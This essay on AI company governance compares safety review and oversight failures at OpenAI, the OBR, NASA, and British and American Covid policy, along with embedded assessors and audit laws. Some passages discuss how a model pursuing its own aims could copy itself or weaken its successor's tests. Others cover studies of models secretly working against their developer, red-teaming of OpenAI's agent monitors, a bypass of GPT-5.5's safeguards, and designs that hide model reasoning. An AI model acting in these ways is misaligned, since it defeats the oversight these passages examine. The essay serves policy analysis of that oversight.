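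Much of the evidence against Altman comes from one person. Kwon's message supports her account, and she had little reason to invent a story in which the review went ahead. But as Harrison Dupré (2026) points out in *Under Threat of Perjury*, she now runs a competitor of OpenAI, and so does Musk.

OpenAI has called the matter "not a big deal". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Altman denied at the trial that he had fostered a "toxic culture of lying" and said he believed he was honest and trustworthy. Neither reply explains what he told Murati. He may have misunderstood Kwon, or he may have thought that a cheaper version of GPT-4 didn't need a fresh review. That view is not absurd, but the board was better placed than he was to decide.

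The same committee had been the subject of an earlier dispute. In winter 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and learned that the committee had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman had not told the directors.

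Musk's lawyers paid David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to testify about how nonprofit boards should behave. He was asked to assume that Molo's version was true, and he replied that a board can't accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. This seems right, partly because a chief executive who can exempt releases from review will be most tempted to exempt the ones that reviewers might delay.

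A month after the dispute over Altman's dismissal, OpenAI published guidelines that let its directors hold back a model that management considered safe (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases*, 2023). This power helps when directors and management disagree about a review, but not much when there has been no review, because the directors may not know there is anything to disagree about.

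A rule that the review body itself decides whether a release needs a review would have closed the gap, and Murati more or less applied it. The body should give its answer in writing and copy it to the directors, so that nobody has to rely on a conversation about what a lawyer thought. But AI companies change their models all the time, and reviewers who must check every small update will have less time for the dangerous ones. Reviewers could exempt routine changes in advance, though someone would then have to judge whether a given change is routine, and that person will often work for the team that wants to ship it.

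### Not asking for a forecast

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is an independent body that forecasts the economy and the public finances. A 2011 law required it to produce at least two forecasts a year, but the Treasury did not have to request one before announcing a particular policy. Liz Truss became prime minister on 6 September 2022 and made Kwasi Kwarteng chancellor, the minister in charge of the Treasury. The OBR sent him a draft forecast the same day and offered to update it for his first big statement, but he did not accept.

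| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 September | Kwarteng announces tax cuts that would cost about £45 billion a year by 2026–27 |
| 26 September | The pound falls to a record low of about $1.03, from about $1.13 before the statement |
| 28 September | The yield on 30-year government bonds passes 5%, from about 3.8% before the statement, and the Bank of England offers to buy up to £65 billion of bonds |
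| 14 October | Truss dismisses Kwarteng, and the Bank stops buying after spending £19.3 billion |
| 17 October | Jeremy Hunt, the new chancellor, reverses most of the tax cuts |
| 20 October | Truss announces her resignation |

Kwarteng broke no law. The rule that made OBR forecasts the official ones applied only to budgets, and the government called his statement a "fiscal event" instead. Household energy bills were about to rise sharply in October, so he had reason to announce help with them quickly. But abolishing the top rate of income tax, which he announced in the same speech, could have waited for the OBR.

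It is hard to know how much of the market reaction the missing forecast caused. Interest rates were rising in most rich countries that autumn, and the day before Kwarteng spoke, the Bank of England had confirmed plans to shrink its holdings of government bonds by £80 billion over a year. Truss's defenders mostly blamed pension funds, many of which had borrowed to buy more government bonds than they could otherwise afford.

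Suppose a fund puts in £40, borrows £60 and buys £100 of bonds, so its bonds are worth 2.5 times its stake. If bond prices then fall by 20%, it has £80 of bonds and still owes £60, so its stake has halved to £20 and its bonds are worth four times its stake. Its lenders will ask for more security. If the fund has no spare cash, it must sell £30 of bonds and repay £30 of debt to get back to a ratio of 2.5. When many funds do this in the same week, their sales lower the price further, and they all have to sell again.

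Economists at the Bank of England later attributed at least half of the fall in bond prices to this kind of forced selling, so Truss's defenders have a point about the size of the crash. But the funds started selling only after prices had fallen a long way, and Kwarteng's statement is the most likely reason for that first fall. Pension funds' borrowing also doesn't explain the pound's fall very well.

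An OBR forecast would have shown investors how much the government expected to borrow, though it probably would not have revealed the danger in pension funds, which were outside the OBR's remit. Without the forecast, investors had to guess, and they had reason to guess high, since a chancellor who expected a reassuring forecast would surely have published it. A published forecast showing debt rising for years might have frightened investors too, so we can say with confidence only that the missing forecast made a bad reaction worse.

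The Labour government that took office in 2024 changed the law. A minister told Parliament that the country had seen what happened when institutions such as the OBR "are sidelined" (Parallel Parliament, *All 3 contributions to the Budget Responsibility Act 2024 (Ministerial Extracts Only)*). Under the *Budget Responsibility Act 2024*, the Treasury must request a report from the OBR before a minister announces a "fiscally significant" measure to the House of Commons. If the Treasury doesn't ask, the OBR must still prepare a report when it thinks the measure is significant, according to the *Explanatory Note* to the regulations that brought the Act into force. It must also give its opinion to the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs, and report as soon as reasonably practicable, according to the tax consultancy Ross Martin.

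According to RegFollower, a measure counts as significant if it costs at least 1% of GDP (about £30 billion) in any year of the forecast. Kwarteng's tax cuts would have easily exceeded this. Measures that respond to an emergency and should end within two years are exempt, so he could probably still have announced most of the help with energy bills immediately. The Treasury first judges whether a measure meets those conditions, but the OBR can produce a report if it reasonably disagrees. The law also deals with the problem in the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, because the leader can't make the final decision on what is exempt.

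The OBR still can't stop an announcement. The Treasury normally gives it ten weeks' notice of a full forecast, so a report that it began only after hearing a surprise announcement could arrive well after the markets had reacted. The law probably works mainly because a chancellor who will get a report either way would usually prefer to have it before the speech, and so has little reason not to ask for one. But a government with a large, permanent and urgent plan may have to wait weeks, during which someone might leak it.

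An AI company could copy this rule by letting its Safety Advisory Group start a review unasked and report to the directors. The OBR learns of measures because chancellors have to announce them in public, but a company can train a model, or let its own staff use a new one, without announcing anything. The group would therefore also need a right to be told about such projects.

### Bringing in rival experts

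Churchill mostly listened to Lindemann instead of a committee. Boris Johnson was less drastic and consulted his official scientific advisers and some of their critics in the same meeting in September 2020, when coronavirus infections were rising again and he had to decide whether to bring back strict limits on social contact. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *COVID-19 Small Group Scientific Discussion* (2023), a briefing paper for the meeting, gives the question as "Should government intervene now and if so, how?"

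The meeting took place over Zoom at 5.30pm on Sunday 20 September. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, attended with five other scientists. John Edmunds and Angela McLean had worked on the official advice. Sunetra Gupta and Carl Heneghan, both Oxford professors, doubted that broad restrictions were wise, and Anders Tegnell had led Sweden's response, which avoided a lockdown. The cabinet secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, chaired the meeting.

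The next day SAGE, the government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, listed a short "circuit breaker" lockdown among the measures it wanted ministers to consider immediately. On 22 September Johnson announced much milder measures, such as closing pubs at 10pm. By 31 October he had decided on a second national lockdown.

The meeting's format was close to what Alexander George recommended, with both sides present and an official who was not a scientist in the chair. Its main weakness was that it made the two sides look about equally well supported. If one epidemiologist in ten had doubted the need for new restrictions, and Johnson had picked five at random, the chance of getting three or more doubters would have been below 1%. It is reasonable to invite more critics than a random draw would produce, since a leader can learn a lot from them, but he has to remember afterwards that they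 were overrepresented.

Gupta also had a poor record on the important question of how many people had already been infected. In March 2020 her group published a model in which, in some scenarios, around half the British population might already have caught the virus. A large survey that summer found antibodies in about 6% of adults in England.

We can't tell how much difference the critics made. Johnson was already reluctant to impose another lockdown, and his chancellor, Rishi Sunak, was worried about the economy, so Johnson might have chosen the same measures without hearing from Gupta. In its November 2025 report, the Inquiry criticised the weak restrictions of autumn 2020 and Johnson's habit of changing his mind. It concluded that a circuit breaker in late September or early October might have shortened or even avoided the November lockdown.

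A few weeks earlier, the government had introduced Eat Out to Help Out, Sunak's scheme offering discounts on restaurant meals from Monday to Wednesday between 3 and 31 August. It did not seek scientific advice on the scheme, as Owl (2025) records in *Covid Inquiry*, a local blogger's digest of the Inquiry's findings. Jonathan Van-Tam, Whitty's deputy, testified that he was "absolutely not" consulted before the launch, the newspaper i reported. Johnson told the Inquiry that he remembered proper discussion of the scheme with Whitty and Vallance, but Vallance said he had not seen it before the announcement.

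Whitty called the scheme "eat out to help out the virus", and Vallance thought it "highly likely" to have fuelled deaths, according to the BBC. Sunak replied that it had prevented "devastating" job losses and had not caused the second wave. He is probably right about the second wave, since infections also rose that autumn in countries without such a scheme. Thiemo Fetzer, an economist at Warwick, attributed 8% to 17% of new infection clusters in that period to the discounts. That share is large enough that someone should have consulted Whitty, although ministers might reasonably have still gone ahead to save jobs.

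In August 2020, US President Trump gave a White House job to Scott Atlas, a critic of the official coronavirus advice. Atlas, a radiologist and health policy fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thought the government should protect old people and reopen schools and businesses. He joined the coronavirus task force, whose members included Anthony Fauci, the country's best-known infectious disease specialist. Deborah Birx, who coordinated the task force, came to distrust Atlas so much that she refused to attend meetings with him.

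That gave Atlas more influence than Johnson's critics had. They had one meeting, with Whitty and Vallance there to answer them, while Atlas could speak to the president regularly and without Birx in the room. Later that August, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention revised its guidance, with contributions from Atlas, to say that people without symptoms did not necessarily need a test, even after close contact with an infected person. It reversed this in September. Atlas also took part when Gupta and two American scientists presented a similar strategy to the health secretary in October. He denied ever advising that the virus be allowed to spread to build up immunity, and he left at the end of November.

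The case for some kind of challenge to official advice is strong. Official advisers in both countries at first discouraged most people from wearing masks, then changed their minds. SAGE was made up mainly of scientists, and nobody had asked it to weigh a lockdown against lost schooling or jobs. Ministers who claimed to be "following the science" were partly avoiding responsibility for those choices. The Inquiry recommended that SAGE recruit experts more openly, which would bring in a wider range of views.

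It would still be safer for someone other than the leader to choose the critics, perhaps a chief scientist from another department. Among thousands of scientists, a leader can nearly always find some with good credentials who agree with him. It would also be safer for the critics and the official body to put their arguments in writing and answer each other before the decision. The government could publish the exchange afterwards.

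If infections double every ten days, they would grow by 23% during a three-day exchange of papers. Publication could also deter good people on both sides. Van-Tam, a government official, said he had received threats that his family would have their "throats cut". An outside scientist with no press office or protection might well decide not to take part.

### Acting before the review, or cutting it short

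OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a launch, as Fortune (2024) reported, but a launch comes late in a model's development. By then, the company has trained and tested the model and often let its own staff use it for weeks or months. If a review starts only when managers propose a release, they can make all these earlier decisions without review.

Some of the dangers also come earlier, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Internal deployment creates further risks because staff may let a model work on the company's own code and research, with access that no customer would get. A model that pursued its own aims could use that access to do a lot of damage, for instance by copying itself or weakening the tests for its successor. A company whose models speed up its own research might also get far ahead before anyone outside knew how capable those models were.

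California's SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to address catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, and the developer must send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks. But the developer doesn't need the state's permission before giving its staff a new model, and the state may not receive a summary until staff have been using the model for some time.

A company can also keep a review but leave too little time for it. In 2024, OpenAI employees complained that the company had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI said it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

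The next year the Financial Times reported something similar about o3, a model that reasons step by step before answering. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, according to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. Some of those involved described the tests as less thorough. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They may have been unhappier than their colleagues, but the same complaint about two models in two years is harder to dismiss.

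OpenAI said in its defence that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. This is plausible for some tests, since a computer can put thousands of dangerous questions to a model overnight. But some dangers emerge only when skilled people have had time to try unusual approaches. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

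Tests have also become longer as models have improved. GPT-6 Astra's browser attack took 41 hours, so a team with three days could have completed that test only once. If the team had stopped the test after 24 hours, it would have recorded that Astra had failed.

OpenAI's practice in 2026 looks more cautious. It released Astra nearly four weeks after warning about the model's cyber capabilities, and spent part of that time on more tests. According to Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, the company then withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons. Test results can evidently now lead the company to cancel a launch. But managers chose the schedule in both cases, and they could choose a shorter one next time if a competitor were about to release something better.

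In June 2026, Sam Altman urged Congress to fund model testing by the Commerce Department and to reject any requirement for approval before release, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). More money would help the testers, but it would not give them more time with a model if the company could release it a few days after handing it over.

To close both gaps, a company would have to bring in reviewers earlier and guarantee them a minimum time for review. Reviewers would assess a model before a large training run, before most staff could use it, and before its agents could reach the internet. The minimum time would start when the testers received the version the company meant to release, and only the reviewers could shorten it.

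This would probably be the most burdensome of the rules discussed here. Many training runs never lead to a product, so reviewers would spend much of their time on models that are never released, and researchers would have to wait for the reviews. Reviewers also learn most from testing a finished model, so a review before training would have to focus on the company's security and its plans for what to do if something went wrong. Testers would need early access, so the rule would have to permit some internal use before the review.

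A minimum review period would delay updates that fix a security flaw, unless the reviewers could waive it quickly. Six weeks might be too long for a minor model and too short for one like Astra. Managers might also come to treat the minimum as the normal length of a review, even when the testers had just found something worrying.

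## Who controls the evidence reviewers see

Even a long review that starts early can fail if managers choose what the reviewers see. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, but its members work part-time and know mostly what the company tells them. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when ChatGPT launched in 2022, later said that the board learned about the launch from Twitter.

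Suppose testers find every serious danger in a new model, but each finding has to get past a team leader, an advisory group and senior management before it reaches the committee. If each passes on 80% of the findings it receives, the committee hears of about half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). This can happen without anyone lying, because each may think that a warning is weak or that a colleague has dealt with it.

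If the committee initially puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 10%, hearing of no dangers from managers should lower that only to about 5%. If an independent source that detects half of all dangers also found none, the chance would fall below 3%. A 5% risk of something terrible might well justify a delay, but the committee would have nothing specific to object to, and it can't halt every release just because managers might have left something out.

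### Why directors need their own staff

Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, argues that an independent board achieves little without independent staff inside the company. His main example is OpenAI in 2024. The preparedness team tested models and reported to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which decided whether to send a case to management and the board. If the team thought a risk was real and the SAG disagreed, the SAG could recommend doing nothing.

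Sam Altman appointed the SAG's members, and OpenAI's policy did not protect them from removal. The directors therefore depended on people he had chosen for the information they would need to overrule him.

Caputo would model the safety staff on independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The staff would report directly to the board, be protected against dismissal, and have funding that did not depend on the company's growth. He concedes that this would slow decisions down and cost money, and that American courts have turned against independent agencies for similar reasons. He answers that a president is at least supposed to serve the public, whereas a company's profits can conflict with the public good.

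I think colleagues may also stop confiding in safety staff if every conversation could reach the board, a difficulty Caputo does not discuss. The staff would then hear less, even though they had the right to report anything. A company could reduce this problem by giving them direct access to test logs and training records, so that they didn't need anyone's summary.

### NASA before and after Columbia

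The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day and tried three times to get pictures of the wing in orbit, which they needed to find out how bad the damage was. Managers did not pursue these requests, partly because the engineers couldn't show that the pictures were essential.

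The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that NASA's safety staff had attended the meetings about the foam but had not raised independent questions. They depended on the shuttle programme for resources and could not do their own detailed analyses. NASA had tried to fix this after it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986 by setting up an independent safety office at headquarters, but the safety staff at its field centres still relied on the programmes they checked and so had little independence.

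The board proposed a technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements, approve any exceptions and decide what counted as an anomaly. This last power mattered because foam had come off on many earlier flights and managers had grown used to it. Headquarters would fund the authority directly and give it no responsibility for schedules or costs.

NASA opened an engineering and safety centre in 2003 with experts who could run their own tests. It set up the technical authority under its chief engineer in early 2005, but a new administrator, Michael Griffin, soon moved much of it to the field centres. This left the authority less separate from the programmes than the board had wanted, because the field centres also work for them. NASA still kept funding for the authority's posts outside project budgets and let people appeal decisions all the way up to the administrator.

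In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still come off part of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if debris damaged the shuttle. Discovery landed safely. The safety staff had brought Griffin a clear objection backed by evidence, which is much more than they managed during Columbia's last flight in 2003.

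NASA flew the shuttle 22 times after the Columbia accident without another fatal accident, but this is only weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the previous 113 flights, and at that rate, a run of 22 safe flights would happen about two-thirds of the time.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An AI company can also bring in outsiders to look for evidence. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "permanent, employee-level access", according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Altman promised the same for OpenAI. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, the day California sued it. It linked the agreements to the White House Accord, under which it had agreed to independent assessments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement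 with four firms*.

| Assessor | What it may see | Whom it may talk to | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with related training data, test results and monitoring systems | Staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports |
| METR | Saved versions of one model in training, samples of its behaviour and monitoring records | No interviews announced | Its findings on that training run |
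| Transluce | Selected models, OpenAI's alignment tests and their results, and safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | Findings, but not results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Works mainly with OpenAI's own researchers | Lessons from the work as it goes along |

All four may publish only after OpenAI redacts confidential information. OpenAI has disclosed the most about its terms with Apollo, whose team of six will work inside the company for four months. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether anyone would notice. For instance, it will check whether training rewarded such behaviour and whether models have attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.

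In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's rules on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

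This rule is partly fair, since employees can be wrong and a company should be able to correct them. But an employee's account is most valuable when nobody wrote the problem down, and that is also when Apollo would find the problem hardest to establish independently. The rule's effect will depend largely on how often OpenAI refuses, and refusing should be a little embarrassing because Apollo has the right to report it.

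METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. METR will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey. The scope of a second METR assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents, has not yet been agreed.

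Transluce has only six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend. The two organisations plan eight more weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would learn how test results inform release decisions. That part would be the most useful for judging whether reviewers have influence.

Goodfire's work looks more like consulting. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz passes on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. This suggests that Goodfire values its independence, though it is awkward for Goodfire to independently assess a company that might buy it.

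### Does this amount to employee-level access?

Altman had promised "employee-like access", and critics quickly complained that OpenAI was offering much less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read Slack, where OpenAI's staff talk to each other. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that she also said only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

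Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of the assessors' teams, and that it can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so the magazine isn't neutral, but the published terms support both points. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements are worth having, though he objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies.

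OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work, said assessors were getting "deep access" to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

Both sides have a point, but OpenAI's announced arrangement is clearly not the one Altman promised. An employee can notice a problem that nobody asked about, while an assessor with a fixed subject and an approved list of contacts will mostly find problems within those limits. The arrangement could still produce good work. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. That job was also narrow, and it gave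 managers information they apparently didn't have. OpenAI redacted parts of METR's public account of the work.

A lack of time can limit reviewers as much as secrecy can. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave outside investigators two days in its offices and later extended this to six. The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers".

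Time has also been a problem for government testers. The UK's AI Security Institute found a general way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version. A reviewer in that position has to rely on the company's word about the version it plans to sell, because the reviewer's own good evidence is about an earlier one.

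### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced its programme on 15 October, a month before OpenAI. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

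UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This is probably the most important difference from OpenAI's terms with Apollo, because an employee with a concern doesn't have to be on a list to share it with METR.

METR also has more freedom to publish. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about the company's risks, incidents and practices, and can demand redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers published. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

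Not every evaluator gets these terms, because Anthropic has three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators do narrow studies and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is at this level. Anthropic chooses its evaluators. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, it still wants them to be independent, for example by holding no shares in the company and taking no money from it.

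METR's earlier reviews show why better access was useful. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's first report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it asked Anthropic to confirm some important assumptions on a checklist, but METR could not publish the answers. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that the public saw only in summary, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes. An evaluator inside the company can look at the underlying records, although readers still have to trust the evaluator.

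Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators post permanent examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic, because big banks get whole teams of examiners, backed by decades of practice. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will struggle even to keep up with the reading. Bank examiners also work for the government, and a bank can't ask them to leave.

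Krell is right that six people cannot audit everything, but they can learn a lot from a sample if they choose it themselves. Suppose 5% of a company's incident logs contain an unreported problem. An evaluator who reads 60 logs chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If managers pick the 60 logs, the sample may contain no unreported problems.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

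Employees will share little with outsiders, whatever the agreement allows, if they think they could lose their jobs for it. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

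OpenAI said it had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It didn't say which information it meant.

Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the three researchers said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. In a letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, including the SSC, which they published on 8 October, they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety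 researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

Later reporting added detail but did not settle the dispute. The investigation apparently began after a press article in September about the design of Astra, which reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible to people. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* says OpenAI suspected the three of passing design details to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outsiders who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with him on Signal, a messaging app. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, says OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2pm a week later and dismissed them.

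The three deny breaking any rules and say that OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. The podcast host Rob Wiblin thinks the reasons OpenAI first gave them were probably a pretext, because they were weak and differed from person to person.

I don't think outsiders can tell who is right. A company may have good reason to protect the design of its best model, and disappearing messages make it hard to show afterwards that a conversation was harmless. But Korbak's job required him to talk to these outsiders, and OpenAI has not published evidence that any of the three gave away a secret.

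The dispute is harder to dismiss as an ordinary leak case because of its subject. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety staff can read it for signs of trouble. The three had warned inside OpenAI that new designs might make models more capable and harder to understand. An outside assessor would want to know about such a change, but companies guard this sort of secret most closely. Anthropic does not disclose architecture even to METR, so its programme might not have revealed this concern either.

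There is no public sign that the SSC has answered the letter or looked into the dismissals. It could ask for the investigation's files, but the security staff who wrote them work for management. The SSC would do better to hire outside lawyers to question both sides, as OpenAI's board did after dismissing Altman in 2023.

The dismissals may also have made the November agreements less useful, because even employees who think the dismissals were fair now have reason to be careful about talking privately with an assessor. Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised much more. After the announcement, Korbak called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back". Both have a grievance against OpenAI, which may affect their accounts.

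### Evidence that managers do not select

The law can give reviewers some evidence that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. Illinois has passed a law requiring independent audits of leading AI developers. A company can't decline these audits or let them lapse when a contract ends, as it could with an embedded assessor. The auditor may still learn little if managers choose which documents to supply, so the auditor's right to choose what to examine matters as much as the requirement to hold an audit.

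Audit laws like this one may not last. The draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated would stop states from requiring independent evaluations, safety plans or incident reports, and Wiblin says it would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite that part and let states set standards for evaluators. The bill would be a bad trade if it removed the audits without requiring anything similar, though there is a reasonable case for having one national rule instead of many state rules.

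Whistleblowers can report things that no auditor thought to ask about. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company. Large developers must let them report anonymously inside the company and share these reports with directors at least once a quarter. At OpenAI, the reports should then reach the SSC's chair, because the chair receives what the directors regularly receive.

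This gives the committee a source of evidence that doesn't depend on each manager's judgment, though a quarter is a long time when a model could be released in four weeks. SB 53 also probably wouldn't protect an employee who took a concern to an outside researcher such as Greenblatt, because he is neither a public authority nor a manager.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have proposed a common standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two companies on standards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

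李's Chinese-language article, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, relays the plans for SAFA, which would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents and accredit auditors. The companies had not decided whether it would test models itself. Some of those involved wanted it to add to the work of CAISI, which they thought might not have the resources to keep up.

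Rules on incident reports could be especially useful to a board committee, because managers would have less freedom to decide which incidents to mention if every developer had to report the same kinds. A common pool of auditors might also be harder for any one company to pressure. Each developer would like its rivals to face strict checks, but all of them would benefit from checks that were easy to pass.

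According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the companies modelled SAFA on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. Most brokers that deal with the public must join FINRA, which can demand their records and fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA, but the plan for SAFA had no such supervisor, and the companies had not decided how membership would work. Meta was not expected to be among the first developers SAFA assessed, and Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards.

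The list of possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the SSC, though the companies had not yet approached everyone on it. Both know the subject well, but Barnes could help accredit her own organisation, and Christiano could help write the standards for the evidence his committee receives from OpenAI.

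## Who appoints, removes and funds the reviewers

Reviewers who have the right evidence may still hesitate to report it if someone who wants good news can end their appointment or cut their budget. In the United States, a president, Congress and a cabinet secretary have each used that kind of power against a well-known group of experts.

### Nixon's scientists

President Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Its members were mostly university and industrial scientists who served part-time. The president chose them and they advised him in private, so in some ways they were closer to executive advisers than to a review body.

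Under Nixon, several current and former members publicly opposed his projects, including a missile defence system. The best-known dissenter was Richard Garwin, a physicist who had led a White House panel on the supersonic transport, a planned American rival to Concorde. The panel advised the government to stop funding the aircraft, but Nixon went ahead and the White House kept the report secret. In 1970 Garwin testified against the project in Congress, relying on public information, and in March 1971 Congress ended its funding.

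After winning re-election, Nixon accepted the resignations of the committee's members and did not replace them. In January 1973 he announced he was abolishing the White House science office too. He said that he wanted a smaller staff and that the National Science Foundation, which funds research, could take over the work. Many scientists thought he was punishing the committee for disloyalty. The same plan abolished two other White House offices that had not annoyed him in this way, so both explanations could be true.

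Nixon had a fair complaint, because a president can't speak freely to advisers who may later testify against him. But if Garwin had kept quiet, Congress would have voted without hearing from one of the people who knew most about the aircraft. The same group can't easily be both a president's confidential advisers and a source of independent evidence for everyone else.

Congress restored a White House science office by law in 1976, so a president can no longer abolish it on his own. The president still picks its director, and Trump left that post empty for nearly two years in his first term.

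### The office that Congress closed

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to give it technical advice, partly because it didn't trust what the executive branch told it about projects like the supersonic transport. The OTA wrote long reports for congressional committees. Its board had six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties so that neither could direct the office's work alone.

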